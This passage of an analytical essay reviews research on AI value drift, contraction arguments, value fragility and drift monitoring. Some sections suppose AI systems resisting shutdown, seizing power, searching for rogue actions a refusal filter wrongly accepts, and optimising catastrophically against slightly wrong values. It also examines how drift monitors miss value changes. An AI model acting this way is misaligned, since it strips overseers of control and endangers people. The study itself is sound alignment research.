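The cause was a setting that all eight models shared. The software penalised repeated words during text generation, and function words are the ones repeated most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the rate started at 302 per thousand and rose to 339 over four generations, and the models began to repeat themselves. The penalties act like the constant training bias in the earlier example, which moved the point where all lineages met away from the target.

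Liu and Han also varied who wrote the pool. In the first run, the results after five generations were:

| Who wrote the pool | Drift (DeBERTa) | Spread (DeBERTa) | Spread (mpnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B wrote half | 93.9 | 9.7 | 19.9 |
| All eight models equally | 83.0 | 8.4 | 21.2 |
| Phi-2 wrote half | 66.5 | 10.6 | 29.3 |
| People wrote half, Phi-2 a quarter | 38.9 | 13.9 | 48.9 |
| Phi-2 wrote 90% | 38.7 | 15.3 | 68.1 |

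In these results, the groups that stayed closest to their original style ended up with the largest spreads. If the original style was the target, the groups whose models differed most from one another had the smallest errors. Human text slowed the drift but did not stop it. In the half-human group, the function-word rate still fell from 211 to 119.

Liu and Han mainly tested whether a dominant supplier pulls other models towards its own writing. No matter what share of the pool Phi-2 wrote, the other models came no closer to it than they did with equal shares, beyond the difference between the two equal-share runs. Phi-2 mostly slowed the group down. Liu and Han split the separation between two groups into a delay along a common route and a departure from that route. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the group was 2.7 generations behind in one run and 2.5 in the other. Delay made up 72% of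 the two parts combined in the first run and 64% in the second, after subtracting what a second equal-share run would show.

This split matters for any contraction argument that compares lineages generation by generation. Two lineages may be far apart because they are moving toward different values, or because one is moving more slowly toward the same values. We can't tell these cases apart from a single distance, but in the second case the lineages may eventually meet.

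### Choosing between the encoders

Liu and Han preferred DeBERTa because it better distinguished a supplier's effect from random variation. Under DeBERTa, the group in which Phi-2 wrote half the pool was 5.0 and 6.9 times as far from the equal-share group as the two equal-share runs were from each other. Under mpnet, the ratios were only 2.2 and 2.6. Their reason is a good one for their purposes and doesn't depend on whether the spread falls, but an encoder that is sensitive to who wrote the pool isn't necessarily sensitive to convergence. The spread under mpnet fell by about 79 in one run and 77 in the other, so random variation can't easily explain the fall.

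A researcher asking whether models write about similar things in similar ways would have had a reason to prefer mpnet before seeing any results. That model was trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so its distances are meant to be interpreted. The DeBERTa model was trained to classify pairs of statements, which gives no particular meaning to the distance between two averages of its vectors.

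The case for mpnet is weaker for the later generations, when some of the text no longer makes much sense. An encoder trained on ordinary sentences might place all such text close together, even if it differs in other ways. Part of the fall in spread could then mean only that the models' text had all become hard to understand. To check this, researchers could ask people which texts are most alike and see which encoder's distances best match their answers. They would need to choose the encoder this way before calculating the spread.

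The choice of encoder also affected the design of the experiment. Liu and Han made Phi-2 the dominant supplier because its writing was initially the furthest from the other models' under DeBERTa, at an average distance of 13.5 compared with a spread of 7.7. Under mpnet, those figures were 107.8 and 100.6, so Phi-2 hardly stood out.

None of these reasons makes either distance a measure of values. A model that recommends confessing to a fraud and one that recommends concealing it might use the same vocabulary and sentence structure. To support a contraction argument, an encoder would have to place their texts far apart, and we would need evidence that it did so across many kinds of decisions.

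### Convergence through shared data

Two earlier studies also reported that models converge when they learn from each other, but they used different distances. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three models a shared database of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the database and wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model was then added to the database. The researchers embedded the answers with a third encoder, nomic-embed-v1.5, averaged the embeddings for each model, and calculated the Euclidean distances between the averages. The square root of the sum of the squared distances fell from about 20 to about 5, an average factor of roughly 0.98 per round.

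An opinion about Bitcoin is closer to a value than the frequency of "the" is, but Wang and colleagues didn't train the models. Only the posts the models read changed, and by the end models had written about 90% of those posts. Without the database, each model would presumably return to its original answers.

Vu and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of real data and one another's outputs, and found that the models' performance on shared tasks became more alike, although the models could also benefit from learning things missing from their own data. Performance is a coarse basis for a distance, since two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Vu and colleagues' mathematical analysis instead follows the parameters of simple regression models. Liu and Han note that influence could build up in both earlier studies, whereas their own models restarted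 from their original weights. They suggest that models converge on a dominant supplier only when its influence can accumulate.

All three studies compare different models within one run, but contraction concerns what one map does to different starting points. A simplified version of Vu's setup shows how much this matters. Two developers each have fixed real data, which alone would put their models at 0 and 1. Each successor is halfway between what its developer's real data would give and the average of the two current models. If the models start at 0 and 1, their successors are at 0.25 and 0.75, and so are all later generations. The gap between the models halves once and then stays at 0.5.

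Suppose the same developers start with models at 2 and 3. Their successors are at 1.25 and 1.75, then 0.75 and 1.25, then 0.5 and 1. Each model's distance from its counterpart in the original run halves in every generation, from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The process is therefore a contraction with factor 0.5, but the spread within a run doesn't reveal this factor, because the two models stop converging after one generation.

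Liu and Han's two equal-share runs come closer to testing a single map, because they used the same eight models and the same method with different random draws. Under DeBERTa, the average distance between each model and its counterpart in the other run was 0.23 after one generation, then 0.28, 0.31, 0.53 and 0.79. New random draws push the runs apart in every generation, so growth alone doesn't rule out a contraction. But if the map were a contraction and the random effects stayed the same size, the growth should have slowed down, and it sped up. The distances are also small, less than 1% of the drift, and there were only two runs.

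A better test would start the same eight models from two very different pools, such as honest advice and deceptive advice, and then treat both groups identically. If the groups' later advice became more alike under a distance chosen in advance, that would be evidence of contraction in something closer to values. The researchers would also need to check whether both groups were becoming honest.

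## Whether a small distance between values limits harm

Suppose a process contracts under a distance that someone chose in advance, and its fixed point is close to human values. This is reassuring only if every value system that close to human values is acceptable. If some of them would lead to disaster, the lineage may have converged to one of them.

### Leaving out one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with values close to ours could be as bad as one with completely different values. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value but no desire for novelty might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another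 mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky thinks that omitting a single value could make the future worthless, and that this is true of more than one value, though not of all of them.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples are weak evidence about smaller changes, because they set a whole component of value to zero. She compares values to human faces. By the same reasoning, faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but she doubts that a system trained on a great deal of human data would.

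A distance may not distinguish leaving out a value from getting many weights slightly wrong. Suppose an agent cares equally about 100 things, and we measure distance between lists of weights after scaling each list to length 1. Dropping one of the 100 values moves the agent by 0.10, and so does making half the weights 10% too large and the other half 10% too small. Yet Yudkowsky might call the first agent a disaster, while Grace might be content with the second.

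Grace also points out that human values are a region rather than a point, since people would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection. Leaving the future to an AI inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other human. This helps the contraction argument, because a process with a small constant bias could settle slightly off target and still be inside the region. Grace makes an exception for systems that only pretend to have the goals they were trained for, because their values could be arbitrarily far away. For other systems, she says nobody knows how close their values need to be.

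### One wrong state in a finite world

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for one distance. Its simplest model has finitely many states of the world. A function f gives the value of each state to humans, from 0 for the worst imaginable to 1 for the best, and a function g gives its value to the agent. The distance is the disagreement rate, which is the share of states for which f and g differ. Developers can guarantee that this rate is at most some number β before they deploy the agent.

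The agent then optimises the world for g. As its power grows, it puts more probability on the states that g rates highest. The function g is catastrophic if this drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the initial probabilities and method of optimisation.

Cross and colleagues prove two theorems about when a catastrophic g can meet the developers' guarantee:

- If humans don't consider any state perfect (f is always below 1) and aren't indifferent between all states, a catastrophic g can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states.
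- If humans consider m states perfect and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g can pass if and only if β is at least (m + 1)/N.

The smallest possible disagreement is one state out of N, so under the first theorem any error at all can allow a catastrophe. The proof takes the state that humans like least and raises its value to 1 for the agent. Under the second theorem, by contrast, if 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about at least 101 states. But this theorem only covers agents that are certain to bring about the worst state. If g is wrong about the worst state alone and rates it 1, the agent is indifferent between that state and the perfect ones, and might choose either.

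In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Humans want both trains to go straight on, and the trains will crash if both turn.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, so the disagreement rate is 1/4, and a powerful agent causes the crash.

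### Counting errors and measuring them

The disagreement rate counts how many states the agent gets wrong and ignores how wrong it is about them. An agent that valued the crash at 0.01 would have the same disagreement rate as this one and would never cause it. The theorems are therefore a strong argument against this distance, but other distances could do better. (The disagreement rate would be a poor choice for a contraction argument anyway. Like the Kendall distance, it has a smallest positive value, so the only maps that contract it are constant.)

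An alternative is the L2 distance between the centred and scaled lists of values, which is a STARC distance for an agent that makes one choice among the states. Cross and colleagues don't calculate it, and the arithmetic in the rest of this subsection isn't theirs. In the railway example, the distance between the two columns is about 1.50 out of a possible 2, which is a clear warning, whereas "right about 75% of states" might sound tolerable.

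The L2 distance gives less warning of this harm as the number of states grows. A junction with 20 switches has about a million states. Suppose each of the four human values in the table applies to a quarter of them, and the agent is wrong about only one crash, which it values at 1. The L2 distance is then about 0.003, but the agent still chooses that crash, so humans still lose 0.9, the whole difference between the best state and the worst.

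This doesn't contradict the soundness of STARC distances, because the constant U in their regret bound may depend on the environment. Here it has to be at least 350. With 40 switches it has to be more than 350,000. In general, U never needs to exceed √(N/2) for a single choice among N states:

1. After centring and scaling, let f and g be d apart. Moving from f's favourite state to g's favourite costs at most √2 · d by the standard of f, because only the errors at those two states matter.
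2. A centred list of N numbers with length 1 has a gap of at least 2/√N between its largest and smallest entries.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a loss of at most √(N/2) · d, as a share of the gap.

With 20 switches, this bound guarantees a loss of no more than 5% only if the distance is below about 0.00007.

Measuring the largest error on any single state avoids this problem. If f and g are on the same scale and never differ by more than ε, the agent's favourite state is at most 2ε worse for humans than their own favourite, however many states there are. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an agent maximising human values plus something else would still create a good world, provided that the addition is small by human standards. It concludes that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, but fragile while people are still trying to define them.

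The largest error is hard to estimate because random samples easily miss rare exceptions. If exactly one setting of 20 switches is bad, an evaluator checking settings at random would have to check 95% of the settings to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking the setting the agent ranks highest would be quicker, but the evaluator has to find that setting before the agent acts on it, which gets harder as the agent becomes better than the evaluator at searching. The largest error may also be too pessimistic a measure to be useful. The versions of EPIC based on the largest entry had almost no correlation with regret in the STARC experiments.

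### Thin spikes and natural mistakes

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, in which a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube and both value functions, f and g, are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Developers can guarantee that f and g differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β, for states drawn from any probability density they choose. However small α and β are, a catastrophic g still exists for every f. This g stays close to f except in a small region around a state where f is 0, where g spikes to 1. If the region is small enough, g satisfies any such guarantee.

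A spike like this also has a tiny L2 length, so average distances have the same problem. This matches the finite case, where the constant grew without limit as the number of states increased.

It helps to assume that g can't change too steeply, because a tall spike then has to be wide as well. In a world with one dimension, a spike 0.1 wide takes up a tenth of the states, and a small average distance would rule it out. With 20 dimensions, a spike 0.1 wide in each takes up only 10⁻²⁰ of the states, so the assumption, though reasonable, helps much less when the world has many dimensions.

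Cross and colleagues make the more important reservation themselves. They show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, and they call their own spike "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but its probabilities depend heavily on the language used to define simplicity.

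Grace raises a similar doubt. She says she can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic, and asks whether we are supposed to imagine an AI that values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a more natural candidate. Its agent can stay in a common state with reward 0, stay at an instrumental goal with reward −1, or move on to a terminal goal with a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in the common state, so even the best policy averages far less than M per step. If the agent's reward function gives the instrumental goal M/20, because its designer mistook a useful step for something good in itself, the agent stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward function.

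If M is 1,000 and the other rewards are correct, the true rewards are 0, −1 and 1,000 and the mistaken ones are 0, 50 and 1,000. After centring and scaling, the distance between these lists is only about 0.05, on a scale that goes up to 2. The world has just three states, so its size doesn't cause the problem. The distance ignores how long the agent can spend in each state, which matters more here than the rewards. People often confuse means with ends, so this error is much easier to imagine than a thin spike. But a three-state example falls far short of showing that AI training produces it.

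### Missing attributes and wrong trade-offs

The formal work on fragility started from omissions like the one Yudkowsky describes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a state by several attributes that humans want more of, which share limited resources. The agent's objective, or proxy, includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could take resources from a missing attribute and use them to increase one that the proxy includes.

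They apply the model to a system that recommends content. Humans value the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards the first two attributes helps at first, and could take the system through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. But if no attribute can go below zero, the proxy keeps rising until they reach about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is below the starting 16.

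Their main theorem is that, under a condition on human values and available resources, every such proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes if a missing attribute can fall far enough. They also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as the world changes. In a sequence of AI generations, each round of correction could be an opportunity to make such an update.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth thinks the model is worth studying but the theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the result depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. Suppose people value happiness (x) plus beauty (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither can go below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. The agent ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each, but better off if they started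 with 2 of each. The theorem is too strong because its condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those too.

Neth also objects that leaving out attributes is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. A proxy might include every attribute but weight them badly, or it might track something that merely correlates with what people want. Bad weighting is closer to the small errors that remain under a contraction argument.

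Cross and colleagues study this case in a third model, where the agent wants more of every attribute that humans want more of, but may trade them off differently. If the range of possible attributes is bounded, such an agent can reduce human value to η or below if and only if some state worth η or less to humans is on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can increase without another falling. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

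The agent's trade-offs in this model need not be close to the human ones, but if they are, the loss can be very small. Suppose two attributes a and b satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1, humans value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b. The agent's choice is worth 80% of the best possible outcome to humans, even though its weights are reversed. If the agent instead values 1.9a + b, humans lose about 0.02%. So if training gets all the attributes right and makes only small mistakes about their weights, a small distance does limit harm, at least for weighted sums like these. Grace's argument depends on this case, and she and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether real training errors resemble small mistakes in the weights or a missing attribute.

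### Values that rule actions out

In an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, examines how human-like an AI's motivations have to be. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world with almost no value. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to take rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than systems whose long-term goals they would trust under that much optimisation. Such a refusal depends on the kind of action, not on how much good it would do in the long run.

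Carlsmith argues that such motivations tolerate more error. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. We can likewise trust two honest people even if they disagree about strange hypothetical cases. He compares the task to recognising cats in photographs. A classifier can do this reliably with a rather inhuman concept of a cat, but producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much better concept.

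For an AI that uses its values as a filter, the disagreement rate is again a sensible measure of distance. Suppose its filter wrongly accepts one rogue action in 10,000. If the AI considers a single rogue action, it has a 0.01% chance of going ahead. But suppose the AI also has a goal that the filter obstructs, and it searches through 10,000 rogue actions for one that the filter accepts. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the AI has about a 63% chance of finding one.

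Carlsmith discusses this danger under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". He also worries that a large enough gain will outweigh the refusals if they have too little weight, and that the AI may become too cautious to be useful if they have too much. He thinks the danger depends on how many routes to power the AI has, which developers can limit by restricting its options as well as by shaping its values. He still says it seems extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power when their motives are strange.

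### How hard the system optimises

The same error can do no harm in a weak system and ruin everything in a strong one. Cross and colleagues use the Boltzmann optimiser as an example of how power matters. If all states start out equally likely, it chooses among them like the Boltzmann-rational agent described earlier, but with every value multiplied by the agent's power k. The expected human value in the two railway examples is then:

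| Power k | 2 switches | 20 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 20 switches, the agent seems almost perfect at a power of 50, because it is still far more likely to choose one of the 260,000 good settings than the one bad one. A developer who tested it at that power would have good reason to be satisfied. By a power of 150, it almost always causes the crash. Its values, and therefore their distance from human values, are the same in every row.

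Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should look for designs that limit optimisation, and mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of its actions, such as the best 1%, instead of choosing the action it values most. With 20 switches and q at 1%, the agent would pick from about 10,000 settings, so the chance of the crash would be about one in 10,000. The other settings in that group are all worth 0.9, so in this example the caution gives up almost no value.

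More generally, the agent is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as it would be if it chose at random. Its chance of choosing a state that it misjudges is therefore at most β/q, where β is the disagreement rate. So the distance limits harm from this agent, even though it gave no protection against a maximiser.

A quantilizer works poorly when good outcomes are rare. If only one setting in a million were good, a quantilizer with q at 1% would almost never find it, and its owner would be tempted to lower q, which would weaken the protection. The risk also builds up over many decisions, and the bound is useful only if choosing at random is already fairly safe.

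A contraction argument runs into the same problem over time, because later generations are likely to be more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance to human values shrinks by a factor of 0.8 in each generation, while the harm that each unit of distance can cause grows by a factor of 1.5. The total harm then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 per generation. After ten generations, the distance has fallen to 11% of its initial value, but the harm is about six times as large. At this rate of contraction, total harm would fall only if the harm per unit of distance grew by less than 25% per generation.

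With quantilizers, this would happen if, in each generation, β fell by a fifth and developers lowered q by a third to get better results. The bound β/q would then rise by 20% each time. It could also happen without any change in how hard the systems optimise. If each successor controlled one more switch than its predecessor, the number of states would double and the worst-case constant for the L2 distance would grow by a factor of 1.41. The L2 distance would have to fall to less than 0.71 of its previous value in each generation for its guarantee to improve.

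## False precision in formal models of value drift

The factors of 0.8 and 1.5 in the last example are illustrations, but several recent papers present similar numbers as facts about AI systems. A number or theorem has false precision when people state it more exactly than its link to the real world allows. If a thousand people rate a politician's honesty from 1 to 10, the average might be 7.314, but the last two digits don't measure anything about the politician's honesty. In models of value drift (change in an AI system's values over time), the problem can be more serious, because a whole argument may depend on whether one constant is above or below 1.

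### An index of goal drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, describe a framework for keeping an AI system's goals stable while it repeatedly improves its own work. At its centre is the Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current answer to a task with its first answer. The index is a weighted sum of four signals:

| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The angle between the two answers' vectors | 0.38 |
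| Vocabulary | How often each word or word fragment appears | 0.12 |
| Format | Length, number of lines, lists, code blocks and similar features | 0.21 |
| Output distribution | The Wasserstein distance between the vectors of recent and original answers | 0.29 |

Experts labelled which answers had drifted substantially, and Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to match those labels. They had 54 observations, from 18 tasks with three cycles each. They give each weight to two decimal places, without a margin of error.

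In the main trial, the language model Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks, divided equally among writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering questions truthfully. Each task ran for up to 20 cycles, and in each cycle the model received feedback on its last answer and tried again. The average index was about 0.335, below the threshold, while quality scores rose by 18.3% in code, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

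Sahoo and colleagues describe the improvement as coming from a new prompt rather than retraining, so a cycle isn't a generation in the sense used in a contraction argument. It is closer to what the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* calls bounded self-refinement, as opposed to open-ended self-improvement.

The index can also be low when values change and high when they don't. Suppose a model advises a user to report a fraud and later advises the user to conceal it, in nearly the same words and layout. The four signals might be 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.1, which gives an index of 0.05. If the model instead keeps its advice but switches to French and writes a long list, the signals might be 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 0.3, which gives an index of 0.48 and sets off the alarm.

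The index also isn't a metric, because it isn't symmetric. The format signal divides each change by the feature's original value, so going from 100 words to 150 counts as 0.5 and going back counts as 0.33. Banach's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the index directly.

Sahoo and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the index with an average width of 0.084, so a typical reading is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. These intervals come from resampling the answers, so they don't include the uncertainty about whether the index tracks the model's goals, which is probably much larger.

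### One symbol with three meanings

The paper also contains a theory of when drift stays bounded. Sahoo and colleagues say that a system is in a "contractive regime" if a constant L is below 1, but they use L for three different quantities:

1. The sensitivity of the index. If the answers being compared change by some distance, the index changes by at most L times that distance.
2. Drift per unit of quality. If quality changes by some amount in a cycle, the index changes by at most L times that amount.
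3. The multiplier from cycle to cycle. If Δ is the expected drift and μ is the average gain in quality per cycle, then the next cycle's drift is about LΔ + Lμ.

They give no reason to think that one number can fill all three roles. Their definition of the contractive regime uses the second meaning, which depends on the scale for quality. They never estimate L, but dividing the average index by the average gain in quality gives a rough idea of its size. (It is only rough because quality may have risen and fallen along the way.)

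| Task | Gain in quality (0–1 scale) | Average index | Drift per unit of quality (0–1 scale) | Drift per unit of quality (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.123 | 0.320 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Mathematics | 0.116 | 0.330 | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| Truthfulness | 0.026 | 0.354 | 13.6 | 0.136 |

On these estimates, all three kinds of task are outside the contractive regime if we score quality from 0 to 1 and inside it if we score quality from 0 to 100, even though the model's answers are the same.

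Separate symbols would remove this problem. If k is the multiplier from cycle to cycle and m is the drift per unit of quality, the next cycle's drift is kΔ + mμ. For k below 1, the drift approaches mμ/(1 − k). Changing the quality scale multiplies μ by 100 and divides m by 100, so the limit stays the same. But someone would then have to measure k, and knowing m doesn't help with that.

With a single L, the limit is Lμ/(1 − L), which is very sensitive to L. If μ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4 for L = 0.8 and 0.9 for L = 0.9, on opposite sides of the alarm threshold of 0.44. In the trial, quality rose by an average of 0.088 and tasks took about 8.8 cycles to converge, so μ was closer to 0.01. The limit is then 0.32 for L = 0.97 and 0.49 for L = 0.98. A developer would have to know L to within about 0.01 to tell whether drift would stay below the threshold.

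The formula also implies that the model goes back to its first answers. Quality can't rise forever on a scale that ends at 1, so μ must eventually fall to 0, and the predicted drift falls to 0 with it. In the trial, the average index levelled off after three to five cycles, with no sign of such a return.

Even if the formula were right, it would describe a contraction towards the wrong target. For a contraction argument about values to work, the first model's errors must shrink, but the formula describes the difference from the first model, including its errors. If the first answer is wrong and a later one corrects it, the index rises. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model is misaligned, the framework measures drift from misalignment.

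### What the monitoring detects

The monitoring is more useful than the theory. It compares each answer with the first one as well as the previous one, so it can catch drift that builds up through small changes. It also checks explicit rules, such as whether code is valid Python, and these checks don't require a distance measure. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of them were fabrications, so a developer knows where to look. The framework also flagged one task in which the model kept alternating between good and bad solutions. That task accounted for 117 of the 170 occasions when quality fell back.

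The trial can't show that the safeguards prevented drift, because Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without them. They only argue that an unmonitored system would probably have drifted more.

The paper also reports two different shares of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%, both with a count of 173 out of 189. The count matches 91.5%, but a caption says 72.5% of tasks did not converge, which agrees with 27.5%, so this isn't just a single misprint. The discrepancy matters far more to a claim about stability than the third decimal place of the index.

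### Ethical entropy

A second group of models borrows its mathematics from physics. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, assigns an AI system a probability pᵢ of pursuing each of several goals and defines its "ethical entropy" as

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ethical entropy is 0 if the system is certain to pursue one goal and highest if all goals are equally likely. Fadli argues, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, that this entropy tends to rise unless developers keep doing "alignment work" to reduce it.

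Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, whatever the goals are. A system with a 90% probability of pursuing the intended goal and a 10% probability of pursuing a harmful one has an entropy of about 0.33, and so does a system with those probabilities reversed. Fadli grants that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the single remaining goal is the intended one. But his law and simulation describe only entropy, so they can't distinguish a system settling on good goals from one settling on bad ones.

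Fadli's formula for the least alignment work that keeps a system stable is

γ = (λ/2) · ln N,

where N is the number of parameters and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and λ = 1.2, he reports a value of 13.64, although the formula gives 13.60. The uncertainty in λ matters much more than this small discrepancy. Fadli cites a typical range of 1.0 to 3.0 for language models, and across that range the result runs from 11.3 to 34.0. His simulation applies alignment work of 20.4, which is enough if λ is 1.2 and too little if λ is above 1.8.

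This eigenvalue also depends on how we write the network down. In the earlier network with one hidden unit and weights (w, v), λ is w² + v². It is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01), although both versions give the same output for every input. Under Fadli's formula, the second version would need about 5,000 times as much alignment work.

The paper's experimental validation doesn't involve a language model. Fadli solved his own equation on a computer, with and without the term for alignment work. Entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 without the term and fell to 0.00 with it, and he reports a p-value of 4.19 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the difference. This shows that the equation gives different results for different settings, which is clear from the equation itself. It provides no evidence that the equation describes AI systems. (The averages and standard deviations also imply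 a test statistic of about 7, and the paper gives 14.2.)

Fadli's follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), does use real models. He trained a classifier to sort responses into five types: aligned help, misaligned help, appropriate refusals, inappropriate refusals and irrelevant answers. He then calculated the entropy of the five shares, which averaged 0.70 for less-aligned versions of four models and 0.12 for versions with more safety training. The classifier agreed well with human labels, so this is reasonable evidence that the versions with more safety training behaved more consistently.

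Entropy measures how consistent a model's responses are, not whether they are aligned. A model that gives misaligned help every time has an entropy of 0, while one that responds to a borderline request with aligned help half the time and an appropriate refusal the other half has an entropy of 0.69, almost the same as the average for the less-aligned versions. The share of responses in the misaligned categories would be a better measure, and Fadli's classifier already provides it.

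The rates in the follow-up are also hard to reconcile with the entropy scale. Fadli reports that entropy in a less-aligned model rises by 0.013 per step. Over the 1,000 steps he tracks, that would add up to 13, but the entropy of five categories can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61. In a simulated chatbot, entropy rose by 0.36 over 500 interactions. That is about 0.0007 per interaction, below his alarm limit of 0.001, so an alarm based on the average rate would have missed the rise.

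The alarm procedure he actually publishes has the opposite fault, because it compares successive estimates from only 50 responses each. If the first 50 responses are all of one type and one of the next 50 is of another, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.098, nearly a hundred times the limit. The alarm would go off constantly, even if the model hadn't changed.

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) uses the analogy more carefully. It describes its version of entropy as an engineering principle, not a physical law, and warns that confusing the two would create "false expectations of 'precise measurement'".

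### When results carry over to the world

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" in *Escape from model-land* (2019) for a hypothetical world in which people judge models only against other models and know every imperfection exactly. They argue that taking a model's results at face value amounts to an expert judgement that its structure is perfect. Fadli's simulation stays within model-land because it tests an equation only against the equation's own solutions, a test the equation can't fail.

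Thompson and Smith describe two ways out, depending on the task. In a "weather-like" task, forecasters can make many predictions with the same model, compare them with what happens, and soon learn how far ahead they can trust it. In a "climate-like" task, the outcome may arrive long after people have stopped using the model, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to reality and say clearly what it leaves out.

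Researchers can test some predictions about drift. For example, they could fit the recurrence in *SAHOO* to the first five cycles of some tasks and check its predictions for later cycles and other tasks. A claim about ten generations of advanced AI is harder to test, because there are few past generations to test it on, and developers may train and use later generations differently.

Thompson and Smith cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of good practice. In climate models, 90% of the results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range, to allow for what the models might have missed.

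A contraction argument needs a similar allowance. Suppose researchers estimate a factor of 0.8 per generation from five generations and predict that about 11% of the initial error will remain after ten. If a new training method then raises the factor to 1.1 for the last five generations, about 53% of the error will remain. More precise measurements of the first five generations would make the prediction look more certain without making it more accurate.

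Thompson and Smith also warn that a model whose structure is only slightly wrong can eventually give wildly wrong forecasts, even from perfect starting data. A true contraction would be an exception because it keeps accumulated error bounded. But defenders of a contraction argument can't use this exception to dismiss the warning, since whether the real process contracts is the point in dispute.

### The case for formal models

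Thompson and Smith don't want to abandon models, and models are worth using here because equations make assumptions easier to see. A reader can find the three meanings of L because Sahoo and colleagues wrote their argument as three propositions. If they had only said that drift stays under control when improvement is stable enough, the confusion would have been much harder to find.

Simple models can also provide counterexamples, which don't need realistic numbers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces alignment to a single number τ between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate T − τ(T + D), where T is the effort people put into verification and D is the pressure to drift. If both stay constant, τ settles at T/(T + D). Under this equation, the gap between any two systems shrinks at the rate T + D.

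If T and D are both 0.1, alignment settles at 0.5 and gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2. If D rises to 0.4, alignment settles at only 0.2, but gaps shrink at a rate of 0.5. So increasing the pressure to drift makes systems converge faster on a worse result. These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't be read as measurements of an AI system's alignment. The example shows that fast convergence can be a symptom of strong drift, so an argument that treats fast convergence as good in itself is invalid.

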